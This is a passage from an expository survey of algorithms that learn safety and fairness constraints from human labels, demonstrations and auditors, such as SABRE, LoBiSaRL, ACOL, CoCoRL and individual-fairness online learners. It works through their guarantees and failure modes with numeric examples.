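1. It sets the real reward aside and gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching any state where the remaining candidates disagree about some action.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the policy that earns most of this reward, using only policies that are safe under every remaining candidate.
3. The robot runs that policy for a batch of episodes, and the evaluator labels the disputed actions in the states it reached.
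4. SABRE discards every candidate that contradicts a label.

At the end, SABRE restores the real reward and looks for the best policy that is safe under all remaining candidates. The robot never has to try a dangerous action to learn about it. It can stop 60 centimetres from someone, and the evaluator can say afterwards whether driving on would have been safe.

A well-placed question halves the range of doubt, and ten halvings would shrink the 60 centimetres between 0.3 and 0.9 metres to less than a millimetre. The robot can't choose its questions that precisely, because it can only ask about gaps it has met, but the number of labels grows in a similar way. With $H$ steps per episode, $A$ actions and a permitted reward shortfall of $\epsilon$, Bennett and colleagues' main theorem bounds it by

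$$n_{\text{label}} = \tilde O\big(A\,H^2 \log(1/\epsilon)\,\log(1/\delta)\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and minor logarithms. The factor $d_{VC}$ measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is, $d_\theta$ how slowly disagreement shrinks as the candidates approach the truth, and $d_\Pi$ how many policies it takes to cover the states that safe policies reach. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples this bound. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least a hundredfold, since it contains $H^4/\epsilon$.

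Let $U$ be the highest probability with which any safe policy reaches a disputed state. The reward per step is at most 1, so the reward shortfall from avoiding disputed states is at most $H \cdot U$ per episode, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 50 steps and a probability of 0.001, that is 0.05. SABRE's exploration steps are meant to reduce $U$.

Under these assumptions, the agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, during or after training, while the bounds on reward and labels hold with high probability. Bennett and colleagues also ran SABRE on a small simulated task with five steps and four actions. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions, learned a nearly optimal policy, and used labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A program supplied the labels and the true rule was among the candidates, so the experiment tested the theory with its assumptions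 met.

### When there may be no safe action left

A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour one metre from a brick wall has no safe action. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, use this example against the assumption that a safe action is always available. An agent has to avoid such states in advance, so they require safety from the current step $t$ to the last step $T$:

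$$\Pr\big[g(s_\tau,a_\tau)=1 \ \text{ for all } \tau \text{ from } t \text{ to } T\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $g$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one.

The LoBiSaRL algorithm gives each action a safety score, which is a sum of known features with unknown weights. A logistic curve turns the score into the probability of a "safe" label. Similar situations must have similar features. There must also be a known conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, that changes the situation only a little at each step. The further another policy departs from this one, the more the situation may change.

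Before each action, LoBiSaRL calculates a lower bound on the current score in two ways and uses the higher result. One way is to subtract a margin for statistical error from the score fitted to the labels, which gives a poor bound when there are few labels. The other is to take the conservative policy's score at the start of the episode and subtract the most it could have fallen since. The algorithm then requires each action's score to exceed the minimum by enough to allow for further falls. If the score can fall by 0.05 per step even under the conservative policy, an action must score 2.5 above the minimum with 50 steps left and 0.5 above it with 10 steps left. If the preferred action scores too low, the robot takes the nearest action that meets the requirement. A Lagrange multiplier controls how far the policy may depart from the conservative one.

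The theorem's condition is that

$$\ell(s_t,a_t) - \mathcal{F}(t, x_{t:T}) \ge z,$$

where $\ell$ is the lower bound, $\mathcal{F}$ is the largest possible fall over the remaining steps, $x_{t:T}$ are the permitted departures from the conservative policy, and $z$ is the required score. If the condition holds, the score stays at or above $z$ to the end of the episode with high probability. Small risks still add up. If each of 50 steps is safe with a probability of 99%, the whole episode is safe only about 61% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 99.9% per step. The theorem as printed raises the probability of an unsafe step to the power of the number of steps, instead of the probability of a safe one. This appears to be a misprint, since it would make the guarantee weaker as each step became safer.

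Unlike SABRE's theorem, this one doesn't bound the number of labels or the reward given up, and the agent gets a label after every step. It also doesn't prove that an action meeting the condition exists, and in a long episode the reserve may exceed any score the robot can reach.

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random grid worlds in which a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only the current step earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. Looking ahead therefore lowered the reward by about a tenth of what the unconstrained agent earned, which is a small loss where one accident is intolerable.

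### Asking only about options that could win

When learning happens in a simulator, an unsafe trial harms nobody, so the designer can focus on asking fewer questions. Suppose the operator has 20 finished driving programs and knows how fast each one is, but not which ones people would accept. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner et al., 2022) treats this as a bandit problem, like the film recommendations. Each option $x$ is a list of $d$ features. Its reward $\theta^\top x$ is known, and it is permitted if $\phi^\top x \le \tau$. The weights $\phi$ are unknown, and the answer to each question about an option is $\phi^\top x$ plus random noise.

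The ACOL algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it distributes its questions to reduce the greatest uncertainty among the options still in doubt, then estimates $\phi$ and puts a confidence interval around each option's cost. An option is no longer in doubt if its interval lies entirely on one side of the limit, or if another option is known to be permitted and earns more. For example, if programs earn 6, 8 and 10 and the one that earns 8 is known to be permitted, the evaluator never needs to judge the one that earns 6. The intervals halve each round, and ACOL stops when no option is in doubt.

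With probability at least $1-\delta$, ACOL returns the best permitted option. Apart from a rounding factor close to 1, the number of questions is at most

$$N \le 8\,\bar t\,\log\!\Big(\frac{|\mathcal X|\,\bar t^{\,2}}{\delta^2}\Big)\,\bar H + \bar t, \qquad \bar H \le \frac{d}{C_{\min}^2},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of options, $\bar t$ the number of rounds, and $C_{\min}$ the distance between the limit and the closest option's cost. Close cases are expensive, because halving that distance quadruples the bound on $\bar H$. With 20 options, ten features, a closest distance of 0.1, $\delta = 0.05$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the worst-case bound is about 376,000 questions. Lindner and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

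In a driving simulation, ACOL needed about 100,000 answers, which would take a person roughly 280 hours at ten seconds each. With confidence intervals much narrower than the proven ones, it needed only about 1,000. The algorithm then had no guarantee, but it still found the right option in every run as long as the intervals were not too narrow. The proven intervals are therefore much wider than necessary, at least for a simulated evaluator.

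Lindner and colleagues also tried an algorithm that tests only options already certain to be permitted. It needed far more questions on a simple problem and got stuck on all the others. SABRE avoids this difficulty because its evaluator can judge an action that the robot hasn't taken.

### Inferring constraints from what people avoid

A learner can use demonstrations without asking any questions, but a driver who never crosses a flower bed may be obeying a rule or avoiding a slow surface. If the learner knows the reward, it can tell these two explanations apart. When crossing the flower bed would have been faster, a driver who goes around it has given up reward, which suggests a constraint.

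*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) learns constraints from an expert's trajectories. Its method starts with a neural network that rates each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). It trains an agent to earn the known reward under the current ratings, compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's, and lowers the ratings of state-action pairs that only the agent visits. A penalty on low ratings favours the fewest constraints that explain the expert's behaviour. The method then repeats the training and comparison with the updated ratings.

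In simulation, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert's performance, and constraints learned from a four-legged robot also worked for a different robot and for one with two disabled legs. But they prove no safety guarantee. Their derivation applies only to hard constraints in deterministic environments, and it assumes that the expert's probability of choosing a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward.

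### Why mixtures of safe demonstrations are safe

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee that doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Their method, CoCoRL, assumes that every demonstrator stays within the same budgets and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, but the weights and budgets can be unknown.

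Suppose the features are close passes and seconds per crossing. Driver A averages 0.08 close passes and takes 40 seconds, and driver B averages 0.02 and takes 100 seconds. A robot that copies each driver on half its crossings averages 0.05 close passes and 70 seconds. The city's rule, unknown to the robot, assigns 10 penalty points per close pass and 0.02 per second, with a limit of 2.5 points per crossing on average. Driver A averages 1.6 points, driver B averages 2.2, and the robot averages 1.9. The robot's penalty is the average of the two drivers' penalties, so it can't exceed the higher one, which is within the limit.

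The same holds for any number of demonstrations and any mixing shares $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. If $J_j$ is the expected total of cost $j$ and $\xi_j$ is its budget, then

$$J_j(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i J_j(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i \xi_j = \xi_j .$$

CoCoRL represents each demonstration as a point by averaging its features, then computes the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The faces of this shape become the learned costs and budgets of a CMDP, which a standard algorithm can solve for any new reward. Every policy whose average features lie inside the shape is safe on average, which is how a CMDP defines safety.

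With only two demonstrations, the shape is a line segment. A robot that averaged 0.02 close passes and 40 seconds would have a cost of 1.0, lower than either driver's, but CoCoRL excludes it because no mixture of the two has those averages. The method has no information that fewer close passes are better. Lindner and colleagues prove that CoCoRL can't safely include more policies without such information, because for any excluded policy, there are rewards and costs under which every demonstration is optimal and the excluded policy is unsafe. A designer who knew that close passes and delays can only add to the cost could admit this robot, because its cost would never exceed driver A's.

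A robot rewarded only for speed also can't beat driver A's 40 seconds. A crossing with 0.10 close passes in 35 seconds would cost just 1.7, but it lies outside the segment. The remedy is more varied demonstrations. If the demonstrators are optimal for linear rewards drawn from the same distribution as later ones, the probability of any lost reward is at most $\delta$ once the number of demonstrations reaches

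$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/f_v)}{\log(1-\delta/f_v)},$$

where $f_v$ is an upper bound on the number of corners of the true safe set. With 20 corners and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,060 demonstrations. The number of corners can itself grow rapidly with the number of features.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which explains demonstrations with a reward alone, lacks this kind of guarantee. Like a fixed penalty, it can't single out the best mixture of the two routes, because any reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes the fast route alone optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning can't avoid this limitation in some constrained problems.

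At a simulated road junction, CoCoRL's policies stayed safe and earned high rewards after about 200 synthetic demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the safe set, and the car waited before the junction. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but often broke speed limits or drove too close to other cars.

### Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm

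Comparisons can rank behaviours but don't show which are acceptable. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) therefore combines them with a yes-or-no question. Evaluators judge which of two trajectories is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single trajectory is harmless enough. The policy should be as helpful as possible while its expected harmlessness stays at or above a minimum $b$, which is equivalent to limiting expected harm.

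Their main algorithm estimates each action's advantage from evaluators' preferences, without training a separate reward model. Evaluators compare trajectories that begin with the action to trajectories that follow the current policy from the start. If 73% prefer the one that begins with the action, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that its score is about 1 higher, and this difference is the estimate of the advantage. The algorithm does this for every action in every state, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. It then makes an action more probable if its helpfulness advantage plus $\lambda$ times its harmlessness advantage is high. The algorithm uses the yes-or-no answers to estimate how far the policy is from the minimum, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ accordingly.

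After $T$ updates with $M$ evaluators per question and trajectories of length $H$, the average shortfall in helpfulness is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same expression bounds how far average harmlessness can fall below the minimum. Its terms come from unfinished training, asking a limited number of people, and cutting trajectories short. To bound the multiplier, the proof also requires that some policy exceed the minimum by some margin.

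The factor $L$ measures how much an error in the share of votes changes the estimated score. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of up to 1 per step, two trajectories can differ by almost 10 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 10-point difference means 99.995% of evaluators prefer the same trajectory. At that level of agreement, a few votes can change the estimated score a lot. $L$ is then about 22,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for any realistic number of evaluators.

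The algorithm did much better in a simulation with ten states and four actions. Increasing the number of simulated evaluators per question from 16 to 64 helped, but increasing it to 256 made almost no further difference. With 64 evaluators and one pair of trajectories per action, each update still takes 5,120 comparisons. A second algorithm compares the whole policy with a slightly altered one and needs fewer questions per update, but its training error after $T$ updates shrinks only as $1/T^{1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many updates.

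As with the two routes, the guarantee covers the average over training, so the last policy may not meet it. The theorem of Liu and colleagues also does not guarantee that the agent is safe while it learns.

### What fails when an assumption is wrong

SABRE treats every answer as true. Suppose the correct minimum gap is 0.7 metres and the evaluator mistakenly calls 0.5 metres safe. SABRE then discards the true rule, and the robot starts driving on when the gap is 0.5 metres. The safety guarantee fails during training, and SABRE never corrects the error because it sends no more queries about wider gaps. If the same batch of answers includes a correct "unsafe" for 0.6 metres, no candidate rule fits every answer. Under the paper's definitions, every policy then counts as safe because no remaining candidate rules it out, so any real implementation would have to check that at least one candidate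 remains.

LoBiSaRL and ACOL allow for random mistakes, but not for a bias shared by all evaluators. If people routinely overlook cyclists, collecting more answers produces a more precise estimate of the wrong score. LoBiSaRL's lower bound may then be higher than the true score, and ACOL may return an option that should be forbidden. Random mistakes can also make LoBiSaRL useless in practice. If an evaluator accidentally calls 1% of harmless moves unsafe, even harmless moves are labeled "safe" only 99% of the time, so no move can reach the 99.9% that a long episode requires.

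For CoCoRL, an unsafe demonstration is the equivalent of a false answer. Suppose a third driver averages 0.5 close passes and takes 20 seconds, at a cost of 5.4. The averaging argument no longer holds, and a robot rewarded for speed will copy this driver. Liu and colleagues' theorem fails if evaluators are more lenient than the formula assumes. If 73% of them call a trajectory harmless when it only just meets the minimum, the algorithm infers a margin of 1 when the true margin is close to zero. The multiplier then falls, and the policy can settle below the minimum no matter how many evaluators take part.

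All the guarantees also depend on the form of the cost function, which is harder to check than an individual answer. If SABRE's candidate cost functions use only distance and the evaluator has seen only adults, the robot may keep the same distance from children as from adults. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation. Including the pedestrian's age would help, but a more flexible set of candidates needs more labels. A missing feature also invalidates LoBiSaRL's lower bound, ACOL's choice of option and CoCoRL's safe set.

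With finitely many states and actions, CoCoRL can avoid the problem by using the frequency of every state-action pair as a feature, but the safe set then has so many dimensions that a few demonstrations cover almost none of it. Liu and colleagues estimate each state and action separately, so they don't need a linear cost, but they still assume that harm adds up over a trajectory. If evaluators judge a conversation by its worst reply, the theorem bounds the summed harm, which the evaluators did not judge.

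Most of these methods don't need a known budget because they learn the limit from people's answers or demonstrations. SABRE and LoBiSaRL get it from safe/unsafe labels, and CoCoRL gets it from the edges of its safe set. ACOL can learn an unknown limit as a constant, but only if the answers show how far an option is from being acceptable. With only comfort ratings like those from the hallway study, ACOL could rank the driving programs by comfort but couldn't determine which to permit, because the ratings don't show what people would tolerate. Liu and colleagues' bound on harm fails in the same way without the yes-or-no question, because there would be no answers to use in adjusting the multiplier.

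Suppose that after an accident, residents demand a gap of 0.9 metres instead of 0.7. SABRE would still rely on its old "safe" labels, and LoBiSaRL would blend old and new answers into one score. ACOL discards old answers after each round but keeps the conclusions it drew about each option, and CoCoRL's safe set still contains the old demonstrations. All four safety theorems would describe a standard that no longer applies. Liu and colleagues' algorithm collects new answers at every update, so it could adjust during training, but its theorem gives a bound only for a fixed minimum. A designer can always discard the old feedback and start again, which is most practical with SABRE because the number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

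## Proofs about learning fairness constraints from auditors

In the safety proofs, evaluators judged one action or one crossing at a time. Unfairness is a relation between people, so an evaluator has to compare two of them. A loan officer may be certain that two applicants deserved similar treatment without having a formula for how similar any two applicants are.

Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, try to avoid needing such a formula. Their fairness auditor is a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't quantify it. Their theorems assume that the auditor never gets tired or misses an unfairly treated pair. Experiments are needed to test whether real people come close to that.

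### A limit on the gap between two people

In each round, $k$ candidates apply for one job. The learner, which is the program that chooses, sees $d$ features of each candidate and gives candidate $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of selection. It then draws one candidate and finds out how well that person does. A candidate's expected value is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that the learner doesn't know. The fairness constraint is

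$$|\pi_i - \pi_j| \le D(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{for every pair } i, j,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of candidate $i$'s features and $D$ is the distance between two candidates, in effect the largest permitted gap between their chances. The learner doesn't know $D$ either.

Take two candidates worth 0.8 and 0.6 to the employer, with a permitted gap of 0.1. Without the constraint, the learner would always pick the better one and earn 0.80. With it, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so the best choice is 0.55 and 0.45:

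$$0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.44 + 0.27 = 0.71.$$

In this example, the fairness constraint lowers the reward by 0.09 per hire. Even a permitted gap of zero would still yield 0.70, and each 0.1 increase in the gap adds only 0.01. The constraint makes the two candidates' chances of being hired similar, but only one of them gets the job.

The distance between candidates could be based on their value to the employer. Gillen and colleagues note that earlier work did roughly this, by requiring that creditworthy applicants have at least the same chance of a loan as those who will default. Under this definition, fairness can never conflict with merit. A college that wants to favour disadvantaged applicants, even if this lowers expected grades, needs a different distance, as does an employer who wants to count only attributes that people can change.

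### How the learner finds the permitted gap

If the same two candidates came back every round, the learner could find the limit by bisection. It would guess a permitted gap, use all of it, and wait for the auditor's reaction.

| Guessed gap | Chances | Expected value | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.750 and 0.250 | 0.750 | Objects |
| 0.250 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.725 | Objects |
| 0.125 | 0.563 and 0.438 | 0.713 | Objects |
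| 0.063 | 0.531 and 0.469 | 0.706 | Silent |
| 0.094 | 0.547 and 0.453 | 0.709 | Silent |

After five rounds the limit must lie between 0.094 and 0.125, although the auditor never gave a number.

New candidates arrive every round, so the learner needs a rule that carries over from one pair to the next. Gillen and colleagues assume that the distance has a particular form, known as a Mahalanobis distance:

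$$D(x_i,x_j) = \lVert A x_i - A x_j \rVert .$$

The unknown matrix $A$ stretches or shrinks the features before the distance between two people is measured, so years of experience might count for a lot and postcode for nothing. For $d$ features, the squared distance is a weighted sum with $d^2$ unknown weights, so ten features give 100 unknowns. A search method by Lobel and others extends bisection to that many dimensions, and the learner runs one copy for each pair of places in the line-up.

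The learner treats the guessed distances as if they were correct and calculates the most rewarding probabilities they allow. Then it updates the guesses:

- If the auditor names a pair, the guess for that pair was too large, because the learner had kept the gap within it.
- If the auditor doesn't name a pair whose gap the learner used in full, the guess was not too large.
- If the learner used only part of the gap, silence proves nothing about the rest, and the search for that pair goes back to where it was before the round.

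In the third case, an error in the limit does no harm yet, because the learner didn't run into the limit and so lost no reward to it. Gillen and colleagues prove that when a guess is too small and does bind, the loss per round is at most the error times the sum of the candidates' values. With a guess of 0.05 instead of 0.1 in the example, the bound is 0.07 and the actual loss is 0.005.

Gillen and colleagues' learner scores each candidate at the top of a confidence interval, a standard way to make sure that promising but unfamiliar candidates get a chance. It estimates distances more cautiously, guessing near the middle of the possibilities that fit the reports so far, so that each objection rules out a large share of them. If it always guessed the largest distance that fit, each objection would rule out only a small share.

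### Few violations, but an auditor in every round

Regret here is the total reward the learner misses over $T$ rounds, compared with a policy that knows both the candidates' values and the true distances and never breaks the constraint. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most of order

$$k^2 d^2 \log\!\big(kdT\,\lVert A^\top A\rVert\big) + d\sqrt{T}\,\log(T/\delta).$$

In the long run the second term dominates. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total loss grows about tenfold and the loss per round falls to about a tenth. The number of pairs whose gap exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ is at most of order

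$$k^2 d^2 \log\!\big(d\,\lVert A^\top A\rVert/\epsilon\big),$$

and this holds with certainty. For a fixed $\epsilon$ the number of rounds doesn't appear at all, so after some point the learner stops committing violations of that size. To get the regret bound above, the designer has to set $\epsilon$ to about $1/(k^3T)$, and the count of these tiny violations then grows with the logarithm of $T$. With five candidates and ten features, $k^2d^2$ is already 2,500 before the logarithm and any constants, so there may be a good many violations early on.

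The theorem doesn't limit the auditor's workload. SABRE, the algorithm that learned minimum gaps from yes-or-no answers, needs a bounded number of labels, but here the auditor has to check every pair in every round for as long as the learner runs. With five candidates, that is ten pairs per round, or 100,000 over 10,000 rounds. Mistakes can also have lasting effects, because if the auditor overlooks an unfair pair whose gap the learner used in full, the learner treats the lack of an objection as proof that the gap is permitted.

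### An auditor who names one pair

Gillen and colleagues end by asking what happens if the auditor reports only some violations or doesn't judge by a formula. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) shows that learning is still possible. The learner approves or refuses each of $k$ applicants and then sees who would have repaid. The auditor names one pair of applicants whose difference in treatment exceeds the permitted difference by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, if such a pair exists. The permitted difference can be any non-negative number that doesn't depend on the order of the two people, and it can change between rounds.

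With so little structure, the learner can't work out the distances, so it turns each report into made-up data. If it gives one applicant an 80% chance of approval and a similar applicant 40%, and the auditor objects, the learner adds several copies of the first applicant to its records as people who defaulted and several copies of the second as people who repaid. An ordinary learning algorithm that fits these records will pull the two predictions closer together. The number of copies determines how much weight fairness gets relative to accuracy.

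Bechavod and colleagues state that both the regret and the number of rounds with violations grow roughly as $\sqrt T$. A later paper by Bechavod alone gives a more cautious figure, $T^{7/9}$, for the version of the algorithm that is fast enough to use. Either way, the bounds grow much faster without the distance formula. Over a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{7/9}$ is about 46,000.

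When applicants arrive at random from a fixed population, Bechavod and colleagues also prove a bound that covers people the auditor never saw. Under the average of all the policies used during learning, the share of pairs in the population whose gap exceeds the permitted one by more than $\alpha + 1/T^{1/4}$ is at most of order $1/T^{1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, $1/T^{1/4}$ is 0.1, so roughly one pair in ten could still get a gap more than $\alpha + 0.1$ above the permitted one.

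### Auditors who disagree

A single auditor may be biased, and it may be easier for the people affected to agree on a panel than on one person. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, count a pair as unfairly treated if at least a share $\gamma$ of $m$ auditors object:

$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb 1\big[\pi(x) - \pi(x') - D_i(x,x') > \alpha\big] \ge \gamma .$$

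$\pi(x)$ is the probability that an applicant with features $x$ is approved, and $D_i$ is the gap that auditor $i$ would permit. When $\gamma = 1$, all $m$ auditors must object for a violation to count, and when $\gamma \le 1/m$, one objection is enough.

Disagreement among auditors is easy to handle because, on each pair of applicants, the panel behaves exactly like one of its members, whatever policy the learner uses. If five auditors would permit gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40 between two particular applicants, and three objections are enough, the panel objects whenever the gap exceeds 0.15 plus the tolerance, just as its third-strictest member would. Another member may be the third-strictest on the next pair, so the panel's combined standard need not follow a simple formula, even if each member's does. The panel result therefore needs a proof that works for any permitted gaps,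 like that of Bechavod and colleagues. Gillen and colleagues' search could fail here because it relies on one Mahalanobis distance for all pairs.

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends the argument to every monotone rule, meaning one where an extra objection can never cancel a violation. In one of the paper's examples, the panel reports a violation if a particular member objects or if at least 80% of members do. When one auditor objects to a gap, every stricter auditor objects too. Five auditors can therefore produce only six patterns of objections on a pair instead of 32, and the panel's judgement on that pair always matches some member's.

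Bechavod also points out that if each auditor names only one pair, the panel can miss a violation that most of its members see. For example, three auditors might all object to the treatment of Abbott and Young, but two of them might name other pairs. Unless the relevant members have a veto, each auditor has to report every objection. With ten applicants, that means going through 45 pairs, which is the workload that Bechavod, Jung and Wu had removed.

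Auditors also have to see each applicant's probability of approval. Suppose a policy flips a coin to decide which of two nearly identical applicants to approve. Each has a 50% chance, so the policy is fair to them, but an auditor who sees only the outcome will object every time. Bechavod and Roth prove that this can happen, so their learner has to show the panel an estimate of each applicant's chances. An outside regulator who sees only a lender's decisions couldn't serve as an auditor for this learner.

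### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If it wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, its records will contain nothing that could correct the mistake. Gillen and colleagues' learner also sees results only for the person it picks, but it can fill in the rest because it assumes that value is a weighted sum of the features. Bechavod and Roth drop that assumption and change the way the learner scores its mistakes:

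| Applicant | Usual score if approved | Usual score if refused | New score if approved | New score if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Would default | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Lower scores are better. Under the new scores, the difference between approving and refusing is half as large but has the same sign, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A refusal always scores ½, which the learner can record without knowing what the applicant would have done. The learner still has to approve some people it has doubts about, or it would learn nothing about them.

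Bechavod and Roth combine accuracy and fairness with a fixed weight of $T^{1/5}$ on the reported gap. Bechavod adds to the reasons given in previous sections for distrusting fixed weights. A learner can be more accurate than the best fair policy because it treats people unfairly. If the weight is too low, the extra accuracy can offset a violation in every round, and the combined score will still look good. He therefore uses a Lagrange multiplier, which changes in response to the auditors' reports.

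| Work | Reports | Permitted gap | Outcomes seen | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | Every violated pair, one auditor | Mahalanobis distance | Person selected | $\sqrt T$ | $\log T$ |
| Bechavod and colleagues | One pair, one auditor | Any | Everyone | $\sqrt T$ or $T^{7/9}$ | $\sqrt T$ or $T^{7/9}$ |
| Bechavod and Roth | Panel with a threshold | Any | People approved | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |
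| Bechavod | Panel with a monotone rule | Any | Everyone | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Bechavod | Panel with a monotone rule | Any | People approved | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

The $T^{4/5}$ result needs an algorithm that stores a weight for every rule the learner might use, which is impractical for large sets of rules. Bechavod and Roth's practical version guarantees only $T^{41/45}$, or about 293,000 violations in a million rounds, compared with 100,000 for Bechavod's. Bechavod can also loosen one of the table's two bounds to tighten the other. For example, both can be $T^{2/3}$ when the learner sees everyone's outcomes.

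Bechavod's method also needs much less computing. Earlier practical versions had to solve $T$ optimisation problems per round to estimate applicants' chances. With a million rounds, ten applicants per round, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, his formula gives about 127,000 problems per round, which is still a lot of computing.

These growth rates leave out factors that can be huge. The full bound on violations for the $T^{3/4}$ result includes a factor of $k^{7/4}/\alpha$. With $k = 10$ applicants and a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.1$, that factor is about 560, so even if every other factor is 1, the bound exceeds the total number of rounds until about 100 billion rounds have passed. I would read it as proof that violations eventually become rare, not as a forecast for any real lender. The algorithms in *Monotone Individual Fairness* and its predecessors may do far better in practice than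 their bounds, but theorems can't establish whether they do.

All of these theorems also use the auditors' own standard to define a violation. If every auditor on a panel believes that applicants from different neighbourhoods are nothing alike, the learner can treat those applicants differently to any degree without breaking the constraint.

### When today's decision changes next year's applicants

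The constraints so far compare only people who arrive in the same round, so two identical applicants who arrive a week apart can have different chances of being selected. Gillen and colleagues accept this because they don't want uninformed decisions to constrain the learner forever. They also note that if the constraint applied across rounds, no learner could guarantee that both the average regret and the share of violations shrink towards zero.

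The proofs hold for any sequence of people, so they allow for applicants whose finances earlier loans have changed. But regret compares the learner with the best fair policy on that same sequence. It therefore leaves out any gain from a different policy that would have left people better off and so produced stronger applicants the following year.

That matters because a rule can be fair at every step and still do harm over time. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2018 result by Lydia Liu and others that fixed fairness criteria can hurt the groups they are meant to protect. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Let a repaid loan raise a person's credit score by 10 points and a default lower it by 30. Someone who repays with probability $q$ can then expect a change of

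$$10q - 30(1-q) = 40q - 30$$

points, so a loan helps only people who repay more than 75% of the time.

A lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The 30 from group B repay 90% of the time, and their credit scores rise by an average of 6 points, or 180 in total. A regulator then requires equal approval rates, so the lender approves 30 more people from group B, who repay only half the time. Their scores fall by an average of 10 points. Group B's total gain of 180 points becomes a loss of 120, and fewer of its members will qualify next year. The lender could also have met the rule by approving only 30 people from group A, which would have preserved group B's gain. An auditor who checks only approval rates would accept either choice.

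### Fairness as a cost over many steps

A CMDP can take such effects into account if the state includes the two groups' credit scores. Let $b_A(s,a)$ and $b_B(s,a)$ be the benefit that each group gets from action $a$ in state $s$, such as the change in its average score. The designer can require the groups' expected total benefits to differ by at most $\xi$:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(b_A(s_t,a_t) - b_B(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\Big| \le \xi .$$

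This is two ordinary budgets, one on $b_A - b_B$ and one on its negative. If the benefit is the change in score, the 30 extra loans now count against group B, so the agent has a reason to avoid them.

Like the robot's budget for close passes, though, this limit applies only to the total. A lender could favour group A for five years and group B for the next five and still comply. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, harm that arrives in ten years counts about a third as much as the same harm today. A limit at every step would rule out the alternating policy, but it wouldn't rule out the harmful policy in the example if the designer measured benefit by approvals, since that policy has equal approval rates every year.

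An agent can also satisfy a limit on differences between groups by making the better-off group worse off. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) instead sets a minimum average reward for every group. In one test, an agent moves around a graph whose nodes belong to different groups. Without the minimum, it does best by going to a node of one particular group and staying there, for an average reward of at most 0.3. With a minimum of 0.04 for each group, the method soon found a mixture of policies that met it. As the researchers raised the minimum, total reward fell and the groups' rewards converged until they were equal.

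Siddique and colleagues build concern for worse-off groups into the objective itself. Their welfare function sorts the groups' totals from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, totals of 2 and 10 score 4.4, while totals of 5 and 5 score 5.0, despite the first pair's larger sum. The best action then depends on what each group has received so far. If group A has 10 and group B has 2, the next benefit should probably go to group B, even when the current applicants look the same as last year's. They therefore add the running totals to the state, much as *Saute RL* did with the unspent safety budget. Their method leaves a trained policy unchanged and shifts its action probabilities towards fairer choices during use. They report large welfare gains in simulation with little loss of performance.

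They apply the welfare function to expected totals, which is somewhat questionable. A policy that flips a coin once and then gives all 10 units to one group has expected totals of 5 and 5, so it gets a perfect score of 5.0, even though the actual totals in any single run score 3.0. A fair lottery may be the best option when there is only one job to give, but if the run is ten years of lending, the group that lost the flip has good reason to complain.

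### Who supplies the definition of fairness?

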